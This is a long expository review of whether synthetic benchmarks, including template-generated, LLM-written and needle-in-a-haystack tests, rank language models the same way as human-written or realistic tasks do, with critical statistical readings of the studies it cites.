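Suppose two benchmarks give four models these scores:

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
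|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 75% |
| B | 80% | 60% |
| C | 70% | 65% |
| D | 60% | 40% |

Four models make six pairs. The benchmarks order only B and C differently, so five pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, and τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and 0 when the benchmarks agree on the order of half the pairs of models. Liu and colleagues treat anything above 0.8 as high, which means agreement on more than 90% of pairs. τ ignores the size of score differences, so swapping two models that are a tenth of a point apart lowers it as much as swapping two that are 30 points apart.

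### Question answering, 2016 to 2020

Liu and colleagues compared 32 question-answering benchmarks using 20 approaches published between 2016 and 2020. Ten of the approaches used pretrained models such as BERT. The answer to every question was a word or phrase from a passage.

The six benchmarks with human-written questions and passages mostly ranked models alike, with τ between 0.69 and 0.94 and above 0.8 for 10 of the 15 pairs. This is surprising because the benchmarks were so different. Crowd workers wrote SQuAD's questions while looking at a Wikipedia passage, whereas NaturalQuestions took its questions from search logs, yet the two had a τ of 0.84.

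Part of this agreement comes from pretraining. On SQuAD, every pretrained approach beat every approach without pretraining. Those comparisons make up 100 of the 190 pairs, so another benchmark that also separated the two groups would have a τ of about 0.53 with SQuAD even if it ordered the approaches within each group at random. When Liu and colleagues looked at each group separately, the human-written benchmarks still agreed well.

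bAbI, the set of simulated stories about people moving between rooms, did not agree with them. Liu and colleagues explain that most approaches scored either nearly 100% or close to chance on its tasks. On the simplest task, 18 of the 20 approaches scored 100%, which leaves no way to rank them. The other two were versions of SpanBERT, and the larger of these was the second-best approach on SQuAD.

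This explanation doesn't cover every task. On the task that requires chaining two facts, scores ranged from 9% to 100%, with many in between, yet the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on SQuAD. RoBERTa (large) scored 87% on SQuAD and 39% on this task, while the older BiDAF++ scored 69% on SQuAD and 100% on this task. To rank models alike, two benchmarks must measure the same strengths as well as produce a range of scores.

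### Random words and lists of facts

Liu and colleagues then tried to find out how little a synthetic benchmark needs to rank models similarly to SQuAD. They built two benchmarks without any natural sentences.

Answering FuzzySyntheticQA questions requires only approximate matching. The generator draws 150 words at random from a vocabulary of about 68,000 and picks one as the answer. To make the question, it copies the words around the answer, leaves a blank where the answer was, replaces some words with related ones, drops others and shuffles the order slightly. One passage includes "Pilgrims chop Prosser draftsmanship 203", and the question is "Pigs corncrake XXXXX 286 airmanship". The answer is "chop", because 286 resembles 203 and "airmanship" resembles "draftsmanship".

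WikidataSyntheticQA uses facts from Wikidata, a public database. Each passage lists 50 facts, such as "Mae Jemison birthplace Decatur". To make a question, the generator picks a fact, removes one part and rewords the rest. For example, if the passage says that Jemison received the Rachel Carson Award, the question might be "Rachel Carson Award honor received by XXXXX". The generator can also reverse a relation, so that "employer" becomes "employee", or replace a name with a category, so that NASA becomes "space agency".

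The table compares these benchmarks and one bAbI task with SQuAD. It also includes NewsQA, a human-written benchmark about news articles, for comparison. The values are derived from Liu and colleagues' published scores.

| Benchmark | τ with SQuAD, no pretraining | τ with SQuAD, pretrained | τ with SQuAD, all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| WikidataSyntheticQA | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
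| FuzzySyntheticQA | 0.78 | −0.24 | −0.27 |
| FuzzySyntheticQA with Wikipedia passages | 0.69 | −0.07 | −0.19 |
| bAbI, chaining two facts | 0.11 | 0.00 | −0.03 |

WikidataSyntheticQA agrees with SQuAD about as well as NewsQA does. FuzzySyntheticQA agrees just as well for approaches without pretraining, but not for pretrained ones.

Liu and colleagues suspected that random words might put pretrained models at a disadvantage, so they made another version of FuzzySyntheticQA with Wikipedia passages. The overall τ rose only from −0.27 to −0.19. Using natural passages therefore made little difference, while changing what the questions required, as in WikidataSyntheticQA, made a large one. The results for bAbI fit this pattern. bAbI's stories are simple but grammatical English and look far more natural than WikidataSyntheticQA's lists of database facts, yet its model rankings agree with SQuAD's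 much less.

Two benchmarks probably rank models alike when they require the same skills. A model can answer many SQuAD questions by finding the part of the passage that resembles the question, which FuzzySyntheticQA also requires. Pretraining adds knowledge of how words relate, such as that NASA is a space agency. This helps with SQuAD and WikidataSyntheticQA, but hardly at all with matching random words in FuzzySyntheticQA.

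However, failed training may account for some of the negative values. Four of the pretrained approaches scored below 1% on FuzzySyntheticQA. One was a version of BERT (large), while another version that differs only in how it was pretrained scored 40%. A gap that large looks more like failed training than a lack of skill at matching. Liu and colleagues tried six training settings for each approach, but tuning each one separately would have taken too many resources.

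Liu and colleagues also designed WikidataSyntheticQA after seeing the other two benchmarks fail. Their result shows that a synthetic benchmark can agree with human-written ones, but someone building a new one can't assume that it will. Small design choices can matter a lot. When Liu and colleagues removed the alternative names for people and relations, every approach scored nearly 100%, so the benchmark could no longer rank them.

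Selecting the questions can also distort a ranking. ReCoRD, a benchmark of fill-in-the-blank questions about news passages, excludes every question that one strong model without pretraining could answer. It ranked approaches better than that model similarly to SQuAD, but ranked weaker approaches differently.

### Tests of recombination

Sun and colleagues tested whether synthetic and human-written benchmarks of compositional generalization rank models alike, and their results were much less encouraging. They used 18 splits of four datasets: SCAN and COGS, which are synthetic, and GeoQuery and Spider, whose questions people wrote. They compared six approaches: three recurrent networks or Transformers without pretraining, the pretrained models T5 and BART, and Neural-BTG, which combines a neural network with a grammar.

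The average τ between two splits was 0.22, which means they ranked about 61% of pairs of approaches in the same order. Some disagreement is inevitable because an approach's score depends on the random seed used in training. Sun and colleagues measured this effect by comparing rankings from repeated runs on the same split, and the average τ was 0.76. They therefore set the threshold for high agreement at 0.7, and only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits passed it.

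| Type of pair | Average τ |
|---|---|
| Same split, different training runs | 0.76 |
| Two human-written | 0.54 |
| Two synthetic | 0.22 |
| One synthetic, one human-written | 0.19 |

In the table, human-written tests agree moderately well with each other, while synthetic tests agree with hardly any other test. Sun and colleagues conclude that the source of the data matters more than the kind of recombination a split is supposed to test. Different splits of one dataset had an average τ of 0.38, compared with 0.32 for the same kind of split applied to different datasets. Their conclusion is more cautious than the case for realism that a quick reading of the table might suggest.

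There are several reasons not to treat the difference between 0.54 and 0.19 as the effect of synthetic language.

Six approaches make only 15 pairs, so swapping one pair changes τ by 0.13. Two unrelated rankings of six approaches will have a τ of 0.6 or higher about 7% of the time. Many swaps also reflect tiny differences in score. On the splits of GeoQuery and Spider that maximize compound divergence, average scores rank all six approaches in the same order, which would give a τ of 1. But this pair of splits isn't among the ten above 0.7, presumably because Sun and colleagues compared individual training runs. On GeoQuery, four of the approaches were within about two points of each other, so they could easily swap places from one run to the next.

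The problem is worse on SCAN. Excluding its random split, 22 of the 42 SCAN scores are below 2%. On the "jump" split, T5 scored 95.0% and the other five approaches scored 0.4% or less. T5 clearly did best, but ranking the others by fractions of a point is close to meaningless. Scores near zero can also make rankings agree by chance. Two of the ten high values are between SCAN's template split and splits of Spider, and five of the six approaches scored between 0% and 1.1% on the template split.

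Sun and colleagues checked whether very high or very low scores explained their results, and found no correlation between the average score on a pair of splits and the pair's τ (r = 0.026). This check doesn't rule this explanation out. The average on "jump" is a moderate 16%, even though five of the scores are near zero. A linear correlation would also be near zero if agreement were poor at both extremes and better in the middle.

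The comparison also depends mostly on SCAN. Of the 45 pairs of synthetic splits, 44 include at least one from SCAN, as do 64 of the 80 mixed pairs. Of the four datasets, COGS, the other synthetic one, had the highest average agreement with the rest, at 0.36. On length splits, Sun and colleagues found a τ of 0.54 between COGS and GeoQuery, but only 0.23 between the two human-written datasets, GeoQuery and Spider.

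Finally, the datasets differ in more than who wrote them. In GeoQuery and Spider, models write database queries, and the same researchers designed both datasets' splits. In COGS, models write logical formulas, a fairly similar task, while in SCAN they produce a sequence of movements. With only two human-written datasets, nobody can separate the effect of human wording from the effect of translating questions into queries. Sun and colleagues looked into this by adding NACS, the reversed version of SCAN. Except on the length split, its model rankings agreed less with SCAN's than with those of the other datasets, so a similar task doesn't guarantee agreement.

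The study shows that a good result on one test of recombination is weak evidence of a good result on another, and that SCAN is not a reliable guide to the best approach for database questions. But the study can't show that synthetic wording is the reason.

One of the two studies tested approaches on items that differed systematically from their training data, and many failed. Liu and colleagues used ordinary test sets, where most approaches got a large share of the questions right. This difference in test items may explain much of the contrast between the two studies. Both studies predate today's models and trained every approach on the benchmark before testing it, whereas people now usually prompt a finished model.

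### Is disagreement a fault?

*Benchmark^2* (2026), a framework for judging benchmarks, treats agreement with other benchmarks as a sign of quality. It averages the τ between a benchmark and each of the others in its field, and rates anything above 0.7 as high. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to measure general ability, but less sense for a diagnostic test, because a test that isolates one weakness should rank models differently from tests on which that weakness rarely matters. By this standard SCAN would have looked like a bad benchmark in 2018, although it revealed a failure that did not show up on random splits.

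*SSP-Bench* (2026), a method for generating new safety and privacy tests, looks for the cause when an old test and a new one disagree. It attributes disagreement concentrated in certain kinds of question to the way the benchmark was built, and disagreement spread evenly across them to weaknesses in particular models. The second inference seems less secure, since a feature of the benchmark such as answer format could affect every kind of question. Still, breaking the results down by kind of question is more useful than a single correlation, which can't show where two benchmarks disagree.

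### Benchmarks written by language models

Many synthetic tests now come from language models rather than hand-written rules. The generated version of DROP ranked the five models tested in the same order as the human-written original, but the generated version of CondaQA didn't match its original's ranking. Two studies from 2025 looked more broadly at whether such rankings agree.

In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) had language models write new questions from passages in 12 existing datasets. They tested 13 models on the new questions and the human-written ones. When a group of five models wrote the multiple-choice questions, the correlation between accuracy on the new and human-written questions was 0.743.

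This figure is a Pearson correlation across every combination of model and dataset. It measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, not how well the rankings agree. When Majurski and Matuszek averaged each model's results across datasets and compared only the rankings, the correlation was 0.91. They used Spearman's measure, which usually gives higher values than τ. In the example with models A to D, Spearman's measure would be 0.80, while τ is 0.67.

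The question format made a large difference, with the correlation between rankings falling from 0.91 to 0.61 for open-ended questions. The correlation also depended on which model wrote the questions. Multiple-choice questions by Llama 4 Maverick had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the human-written ones, compared with 0.25 for those by the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Newer or larger models didn't always write better questions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote long questions that gave away so much that every model scored nearly 100%, and the correlation in accuracy was only 0.28.

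Many of the human-written questions made no sense without their passage, so Llama 4 Maverick reworded them. It also wrote the wrong answers for the multiple-choice version. This could make the human-written and synthetic questions more alike, and may explain why Maverick's own questions matched the human-written ones best. Majurski and Matuszek report that using two other models for the rewording made little difference. They also recreated six subjects from MMLU-Pro, an established multiple-choice benchmark, using only textbooks, and got a rank correlation of 0.83 with the original. That comparison is more convincing because the original questions didn't come from the same passages. However, the 13 models ranged from very small to fairly strong, and such a mixed group is easier to rank than models of similar ability.

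Many companies use systems that search a collection of documents and pass the most relevant excerpts to a language model, which writes the answer. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) tested whether generated questions could help a developer choose how to set up such a system. They used two public datasets and two datasets of real users' questions from a software company. GPT-4o wrote 100 new questions for each dataset.

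One experiment kept the language model fixed and varied the search, for example by retrieving one, five or ten excerpts. The generated and human questions mostly ranked these settings alike. The average τ was 0.84 when answers were scored with BLEU, which counts overlapping words, and 0.67 with a measure of similarity in meaning. The other experiment kept the search fixed and compared five language models. The generated and human questions ranked the models considerably differently, and on some measures the rankings were partly reversed.

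van Elburg and colleagues suggest two reasons. GPT-4o's questions were simpler and more specific than those of real users, and they may have favoured models that write like GPT-4o, which was itself one of the five. Both effects should matter less when every system uses the same language model.

Ranking the search settings was also easier, because retrieving more text usually helped, and a crude test can detect that. Results on the generated questions still suggested that the single best excerpt was usually enough, while results on the human-written questions showed that it often wasn't. A developer who relied on the generated questions might choose a setting that retrieves too little.

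These results are rough. With four search settings, swapping two adjacent settings in the ranking changes τ by 0.33, and with five language models a swap changes it by 0.2. Samples of about 100 questions also make rankings unstable. *BenchBrowser* (2026), a tool for checking what benchmarks cover, measures this instability by drawing two random samples from the same benchmark and calculating τ between them. If two samples of 100 human-written questions agree only moderately, generated questions shouldn't be expected to agree with human-written ones any better. Van Elburg and colleagues didn't report how well two samples of their human-written questions agree.

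### Larger comparisons

Low agreement isn't limited to synthetic tests. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks and found contradictory rankings even among benchmarks for similar skills. The paper suggests giving every model the same training on a benchmark before testing it, so that none has an advantage from earlier training on similar tasks. According to papernotes' summary, this raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76.

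*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect without extra training data. Models ranked quite differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems, until the researchers adapted each model to the task. Unfamiliarity is a particular risk with synthetic benchmarks because their formats are often unusual, so a low rank may just mean that a model has rarely seen anything like the test.

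Even the mix of questions can change a ranking. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes an experiment that repeatedly drew 1,000 questions from one large pool in different proportions, with some of the proportions copied from other benchmarks. The overall ranking stayed roughly the same, but individual models changed places. A generator's default settings also determine the mix of questions, often without anyone having considered whether it resembles the mix in real use.

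*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of synthetic and human-written text, and it concerns library catalogues. Bommarito had 25 language models write 62,899 documents with known subjects, genres and audiences. He then ranked 24 embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. The main task was to sort texts into 21 subject classes. Bommarito ranked the models on the synthetic documents and on two human-written collections: passages from Project Gutenberg books and records from library catalogues.

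| Collections compared | τ |
|---|---|
| Synthetic documents and book passages | 0.76 |
| Synthetic documents and catalogue records | 0.65 |
| Book passages and catalogue records | 0.84 |

The two human-written collections agreed most closely with each other, but the uncertainty is large enough that the difference could be due to chance. Before running three more kinds of task, including search and clustering, Bommarito published the level of agreement that would count as success, and all three reached it. These tasks reuse the same texts and subject labels, so they aren't independent confirmations. The rankings also cover only small and medium-sized embedding models. Bommarito also tested four text-generating models, but only on the synthetic documents, so the results don't show whether their rankings would carry over to human-written text.

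Rank correlations based on a small group of models can be misleading. In the same project, the rank correlation between sorting the synthetic documents by subject and sorting them by genre was 0.45 after nine models had finished and 0.82 with all 24. The first nine were all small models, which made them harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues had only six approaches, so their result calls for similar caution.

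Bommarito also found that a shortcut can inflate scores while barely changing the ranking. The synthetic documents named their own subject about three times as often as the book passages did. Deleting the words that named the subject lowered the average score by about 3.4 points out of 100, while deleting as many random words made almost no difference. But the rankings before and after the subject words were deleted had a correlation of 0.987, because the shortcut helped all the models by similar amounts.

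The scores themselves were lower on human-written text. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.88 out of 1 when Bommarito trained and tested it on the synthetic documents, but 0.32 when the test used book passages. Training it on the book passages raised that to 0.51, still below 0.88, so the passages were also harder to classify. On the catalogue records, however, the classifier did worse after training on the human-written book passages (0.21) than after training on the synthetic documents (0.41), which share more of the catalogue's vocabulary.

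## Do synthetic tests predict performance on real long documents?

Two benchmarks can rank models alike and still both be poor guides to practical work. Researchers have tested most directly whether synthetic tests predict practical performance by studying how models read long documents. Developers releasing models that could take in a text as long as a novel relied heavily on synthetic tests, because planting a fact somewhere in a long text and asking for it was a quick way to check that a model could use the whole text. Other researchers then gave models more realistic tasks, such as summarizing long documents, and compared the scores with those from the synthetic tests.

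### Needles and haystacks

The best-known of these tests is the needle in a haystack, which Gregory Kamradt published in 2023. The researcher takes a long text (the haystack), often a collection of essays by the investor Paul Graham, and inserts an unrelated sentence (the needle). The model must answer a question that only this sentence answers. The researcher repeats the test with longer texts and different needle positions to see where the model starts to miss the needle.

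RULER, which Cheng-Ping Hsieh and colleagues introduced in 2024, turned this into a family of tasks. A typical needle links a word to a number, such as "the magic number for lantern is 48213". In the multi-key version, the text also gives numbers for other words as distractors. In the multi-value version, "lantern" has several numbers and the model must report them all. Another task, variable tracking, scatters statements such as X = 48213, Y = X and Z = Y through the text, and the model must list the variables that have the value 48213.

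*100-LongBench* (2025) describes the needle test and RULER as the leading tools for testing long-context ability, and notes that researchers can control both the length of the text and the position of the answer. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing HELMET* (2025), the more realistic alternatives, older question-answering datasets, often had fewer than 32,000 tokens per document, when new models could accept 128,000 or more. Many also required a model that already followed instructions, so developers couldn't use them earlier in training. Long natural documents are still hard to find, so *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which extended its model's limit to 256,000 tokens, relied heavily on synthetic data.

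### What needle scores predict

HELMET is a benchmark that combines a synthetic task with more realistic ones. Its designers tested 59 models on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, in seven categories:

- Recall: finding planted facts, as in RULER.
- Retrieval-augmented generation: answering a question from passages that a search has returned, many of them irrelevant.
- Citation: writing an answer that cites its sources.
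- Re-ranking: sorting passages by how relevant they are to a query.
- In-context learning: picking up a task from many examples in the prompt.
- Long-document question answering.
- Summarization.

The researchers kept some control over length. In most categories they could add passages or examples, and for the last two they chose natural documents well over 100,000 tokens long, which they could shorten.

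Scores on the simple needle test did not correlate well with scores on summarization or citation. More complex synthetic tasks, such as RULER's multi-value version, correlated better. This makes sense, since a model that has to find every number for "lantern" must draw on several parts of a text, as it must for a summary or a cited answer.

The simple test fails as a predictor largely because nearly every model gets nearly everything right. As with the simplest bAbI tasks, this saturation leaves almost no differences between models to compare with their other scores. A low score on a saturated test can still reveal that a model is broken, but the test can't help anyone choose among models that work.

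Saturation also hides the effect of length. Hugging Face reports that even GPT-4o and Gemini got much worse at re-ranking as the input grew, a decline that the synthetic scores didn't show.

Scores in the realistic categories don't correlate very well with each other either. Summarization and citation had little correlation, and in-context learning had the lowest correlation with the rest. So no single test, synthetic or natural, can predict them all. A company that wants to summarize court filings needs evidence about summarization, because a good score for question answering on real documents may be a poor substitute.

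Later researchers sometimes overstate these findings. *Uncertainty-gated selection for block-sparse attention* (2026), which describes a way to process long texts with less computation, cites HELMET for the claim that synthetic tests don't predict performance on applied tasks, but still uses RULER's needle tasks as one of its main benchmarks, alongside a set of real tasks. HELMET itself is less dismissive of synthetic tests. It recommends its recall and retrieval-augmented categories for quick checks during development, because they run quickly and correlate reasonably well with the other realistic tasks.

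### Biographies among biographies

If the more demanding synthetic tasks predict better, it should be possible to design one that predicts well. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to do this with LongBioBench, in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*. They objected that a needle about a magic number stands out in an essay about start-ups, so a model might find it by noticing that it doesn't belong. BABILong, which hides bAbI's stories in long texts, has the same weakness.

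In LongBioBench, both the needle and the haystack consist of invented biographies. The generator gives each person a name, a date of birth, a birthplace, a hobby, a university, a degree subject and a city of work, then inserts these into sentence templates written by people. One resulting sentence reads "The hobby of Andrew Xavier Jimenez is radio-controlled model collecting." A text of 128,000 tokens contains about 1,250 of these biographies, so to answer a question about one person's hobby, a model has to find the right sentence among hundreds with the same form.

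The researcher can set the length of the text, the number of facts the model needs, their position, and how many of the other biographies mention the same kind of fact. The tasks start with plain retrieval and get harder:

- The model finds one fact, or two, five or ten facts about different people, in which case every answer has to be right.
- The wording changes, so that a biography might say that someone improved their skills by working in Dhaka, and the question asks for the city. In a harder version, people introduce themselves and their names appear only once, at the start.
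- The model calculates with what it finds. If Ana is 61 and Ben is 43, their ages differ by 18 years. It may also have to rank people by age.
- One biography refers to another. Ben's birthplace is the same as Ana's, so the model has to look up Ana.
- The model has to find any two people whose ages differ by a given number of years.
- The model cites the biography that contains its answer.
- The researchers delete the fact, and the model should reply that the text doesn't state it.

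A model that refused every question in the last task would look careful, so the researchers give credit only if the model both answers correctly when the fact is present and refuses when it is missing.

Before using the benchmark, Yang and colleagues checked that length was the main source of difficulty. With only 2,000 tokens of text, almost all the models scored nearly 100% on every task except finding two people with a given age difference. Two models that received the questions without any biographies failed, as expected, because the people are fictional.

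### What 18 models could do

Models did best on retrieval. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o scored 98.0% on the understanding tasks, which cover retrieval and changes of wording, but 66.5% on the reasoning tasks, which was still the highest reasoning score of any model. On citation and refusal it scored 54.6%, well behind the smaller GPT-4o-mini at 88.8%. A developer who tested only retrieval would have found GPT-4o almost perfect and missed its tendency to answer when it shouldn't or to cite the wrong source.

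Models also did much worse on reasoning questions, where one biography refers to another, than on retrieving the same number of separate facts, even though the prompts included two worked examples for the reasoning questions and none for retrieval. The models could evidently find the facts but had trouble connecting them.

Models can do very badly when they have to decide what to look for, as when they search for two people with a given age difference. A 2,000-token text has about 13 biographies, which make 78 pairs. A 128,000-token text has about 1,348 biographies, which make over 900,000 pairs, so thousands of pairs should have the right age difference. The task should therefore get easier as the text grows, but no model got more than 30% right at the longest setting.

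Cao, Zou and Wang (2025) point out in *SYNC* that many synthetic benchmarks use a different text for each task, so a low score may reflect the text rather than the task. In each of their subject areas, such as translation or understanding graphs, they use one text to test retrieval, following a chain of facts and answering a question about the whole text. The 14 models they tested still did substantially worse on the harder tasks.

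Results at one length can be poor predictors of results at another. The project's results page, *LongBio Benchmark*, gives each model's average score across understanding, reasoning and trustworthiness (citation and refusal).

| Model | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 76.7 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.5 | 26.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.9 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9 | 42.1 |
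| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 64.3 | 64.6 |

The top three models score within a point of each other at 64,000 tokens. At 128,000, one still works well but the other two have largely collapsed, although their advertised limit is about 131,000 tokens. That length is well within the advertised limit of the two Qwen models in the table, which is about a million tokens.

The table also weakens one of the arguments against older benchmarks. HELMET calls it counterintuitive that some of them rank Llama 3.1 8B above the much larger 70B version. LongBioBench also ranks the 8B model higher at 128,000 tokens, but it ranks the 70B model higher at 64,000. The larger model may be worse near its context limit, so a surprising ranking isn't enough to show that a test is faulty.

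### Why some needles are easy to find

A few models did better at calculating age differences than at retrieving two facts, even though the calculation requires finding both ages first. Yang and colleagues suspected that these models found numbers more easily than words, so they sorted the retrieval questions by type of fact. InternLM3-8B, ProLong-8B and Qwen2.5-7B all did best on dates of birth. The age questions included worked examples, which may partly explain why models did better on them, but not why dates were easier than hobbies within the retrieval task. RULER's needles are mostly numbers, so it probably overestimates how well some models find other kinds of information.

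To test the effect of an out-of-place needle, Yang and colleagues moved the relevant biographies into a haystack of Paul Graham's essays and kept the questions the same. Qwen2.5-7B-1M did better with the essays than with the original haystack, by 7.9% when it had to retrieve a single fact, and by 28.3% and then 88.9% as it had to retrieve more. They conclude that models use the mismatch as a shortcut when a task gets harder.

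The growth of the gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because an answer is scored as correct only if every fact is right. Suppose a model finds each fact 99.9% of the time among essays and 92% of the time among biographies, a gap of about 8 points. If its errors are independent, it will get ten out of ten right 99% of the time among essays and 43% of the time among biographies, a gap of 56 points, even though it searches the same way. The scoring could therefore produce much of the increase.

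Swapping the haystack also changes two things at once, because a biography looks out of place among essays and the essays contain no other people's hobbies to confuse the model. Yang and colleagues isolated the second factor in another experiment. They used only biographies, kept the length and task fixed, and varied how often the other biographies mentioned the kind of fact in the question. Accuracy fell sharply as these similar facts became more common. On the age calculations, the model also did worse when the relevant biographies were in the middle of the text.

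Distractors that resemble the target, such as CLUTRR's extra family relations, therefore make a task harder. They are also common in real documents. A contract may contain a dozen deadlines, and someone who asks about the notice period needs only that one. An essay with a single magic number in it has no similar distractors.

### How closely LongBioBench tracks HELMET

Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.853 between LongBioBench and HELMET at 128,000 tokens, across the 12 models tested on both. This is impressive for a test made entirely of invented people and template sentences, and it suggests that a synthetic test can track performance on realistic tasks without any natural text.

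With 12 models, though, the estimate is rough. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation *r* over *n* models is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

For *r* = 0.853 and *n* = 12, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.55 to 0.96, so LongBioBench scores might account for anywhere from 30% to over 90% of the variation in HELMET scores.

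The paper also gives a correlation of 0.559, but it's unclear which benchmarks this compares. It says that LongBioBench correlates more strongly with HELMET "than with other existing purely synthetic dataset RULER". Read literally, 0.559 is the correlation between LongBioBench and RULER, which shows that the two synthetic tests differ but not how well RULER predicts anything. The researchers may instead have meant that 0.559 is RULER's correlation with HELMET, which would support their case much better. Nothing else in the paper shows which reading is right. Even on the second reading, the range for 0.559 would be roughly −0.02 to 0.86 if it also covers 12 models. This overlaps heavily with the range for LongBioBench, so chance could explain much of the difference.

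Some of the 0.853 correlation may come from models that stop working at this length. The averages on the results page range from 3.2 to 73.0 at 128,000 tokens. A model that stops working will do badly on almost any test of that length, and a few such models can produce a high correlation even if the test can't rank the good ones. Repeating the comparison at 32,000 or 64,000 tokens, where fewer models stop working, would show how much this matters. HELMET also includes a synthetic recall category, so if the correlation used its overall score, LongBioBench was partly predicting performance on another synthetic task.

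General ability can also create a correlation, because a stronger model tends to do better on both tests even when the texts are short. *100-LongBench* therefore introduces a measure that separates a model's basic ability from its ability with long texts. A model that drops from 90% on short texts to 60% on long ones has lost more to length than one that drops from 60% to 55%, although it still has the higher score. This problem affects LongBioBench less than most benchmarks because nearly every model does almost perfectly on its short texts. HELMET's tasks are harder even on short texts, so its scores reflect both kinds of ability.

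### Tests from 2026

More recent work suggests that the choice of synthetic task matters more than whether the text is synthetic. *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs* (2026) uses Spearman's rank correlation to compare scores on several synthetic tests with the average score across realistic long-document benchmarks.

| Synthetic test | Correlation with realistic average |
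|---|---|
| Needle test, the study's own version | 0.95 |
| Resisting interference, the study's own | 0.94 |
| Reasoning with calculations, the study's own | 0.94 |
| GSM-Infinite | 0.70 |
| OOLONG-synth | 0.17 |

The needle test with the 0.95 correlation is a new version, and it may spread models' scores enough to rank them, which the saturated original did not. This may explain why the result seems to contradict HELMET. The high correlations also don't establish the study's interpretation that each test measures a separate skill. If scores for finding a fact and for calculating with it both follow the realistic average this closely, both tests may be measuring how good a model is overall.

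Saturation is still a problem when comparing small changes to a model. *CoPE* (2026) proposes a change to how models represent the position of each word. With texts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, every method in its comparison scored almost perfectly on RULER's basic needle task and on the multi-key version, despite large differences on realistic tasks. Adding similar distractors is therefore not enough if the task remains too easy. On another synthetic task, which involves looking up numbers, accuracy was about 35% for all the methods from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, so the task was hard but revealed almost nothing about the effect of length. The paper used HELMET instead.

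Generated tests can also expose weaknesses that older benchmarks miss, but showing that these weaknesses matter in use takes more evidence. *SynthDocBench* (2026) tests models that read documents as images. Its generator independently varies length, layout, the mix of text and pictures, and question type. Seven leading models got sharply worse as documents grew longer and had trouble understanding charts in long ones. For five of the six models in one analysis, the middle third of a document was the hardest. The researchers suggest that models may have overfitted to quirks of the existing benchmarks. The generated documents may also have quirks of their own, and only a comparison with real reports of the same length could tell these explanations apart.

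*LongBench Pro* (2026) goes back to using only natural long documents, in English and Chinese, with questions that people and models wrote together. It sorts tasks by length, difficulty and how much of the document they require, which recovers some of the detail that a synthetic test generator provides.

All of these correlations predate the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may well saturate tests that separated their predecessors, and a correlation of 0.85 or 0.95 from an older group would then no longer apply. Anyone using a synthetic test as a stand-in for real documents has to repeat the comparison with current models, at the length they care about.

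A controlled test that doesn't predict performance across a range of tasks can still help developers answer a narrower question. The AliceAI team found that its model had come to rely too heavily on documents in the prompt after training in which the only synthetic long texts were questions about supplied documents. To measure this, the team asked the model factual questions with and without added documents that didn't contain the answer. People who use the model with a search engine will regularly give it such documents.

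## Do gains on synthetic tasks carry over to real ones?

A correlation between two tests doesn't explain why they agree, since general ability can raise the scores on both. Researchers can get closer to the reason by improving a model on a synthetic task and measuring whether it also improves on a real one. If it does, the two tasks share something that a designer can build into a model or that a model can learn.

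Synthetic and real tasks may have only trivial things in common, though. Training on puzzles might only teach a model to put its answer where the scoring program looks for it, or to write more before it answers. The strength of the evidence from these experiments therefore depends on how well they control for such effects.

### Changing the Transformer to suit SCAN

Early attempts changed the network's design. On CFQ, Furrer and colleagues found no significant improvement from either CGPS, a network specialized for SCAN, or a network designed to learn algorithms. But CFQ is also a generated test, so these results provide little evidence about natural text.

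Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021), in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, tested translation between real languages. Convolutional networks, which combine each word only with its near neighbours, do much better on "jump" than Transformers, so the researchers gave the Transformer a gate that lets each layer turn down the information it gathers from other words, and combined it with various ways of favouring nearby words. The most successful version learns how much weight to give words at each distance.

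The table shows accuracy on "jump", BLEU scores for translation, and the results of a French test described below.

| Version of the Transformer | SCAN "jump" | German to English | Nepali to English | English to Nepali | French test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.4% | 34.64 | 7.94 | 4.43 | 64% |
| Gate only | 17.2% | 34.28 | 7.58 | 4.36 | 70% |
| Gate and convolutions | 25.7% | 33.44 | 7.59 | 4.63 | 67% |
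| Gate and fixed window | 33.6% | 34.32 | 7.44 | 4.12 | 68% |
| Gate and learned distances | 43.0% | 34.66 | 8.40 | 5.01 | 73% |

With plentiful data, as in German to English, the best SCAN version gained a negligible 0.02 BLEU points. With scarce data, it raised BLEU scores for translation between English and Nepali or Sinhala by 3.6% to 13.1%. These are relative gains on very low scores. The 13.1% gain is a rise from 4.43 to 5.01, and translations that score this low are usually barely usable.

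The French test copies the structure of the "jump" test. Some French adjectives come before the noun and others after it, so "new response" is "nouvelle réponse" but "specific response" is "réponse spécifique". Chaabouni and colleagues filtered about 1.6 million sentence pairs from European Parliament debates so that each of eight nouns occurred with only one adjective. "Response", for example, occurred only with "specific", while "new" occurred with many other nouns. The 659 test sentences contained combinations like "new response". The noun corresponds to "jump" and the adjective to "twice".

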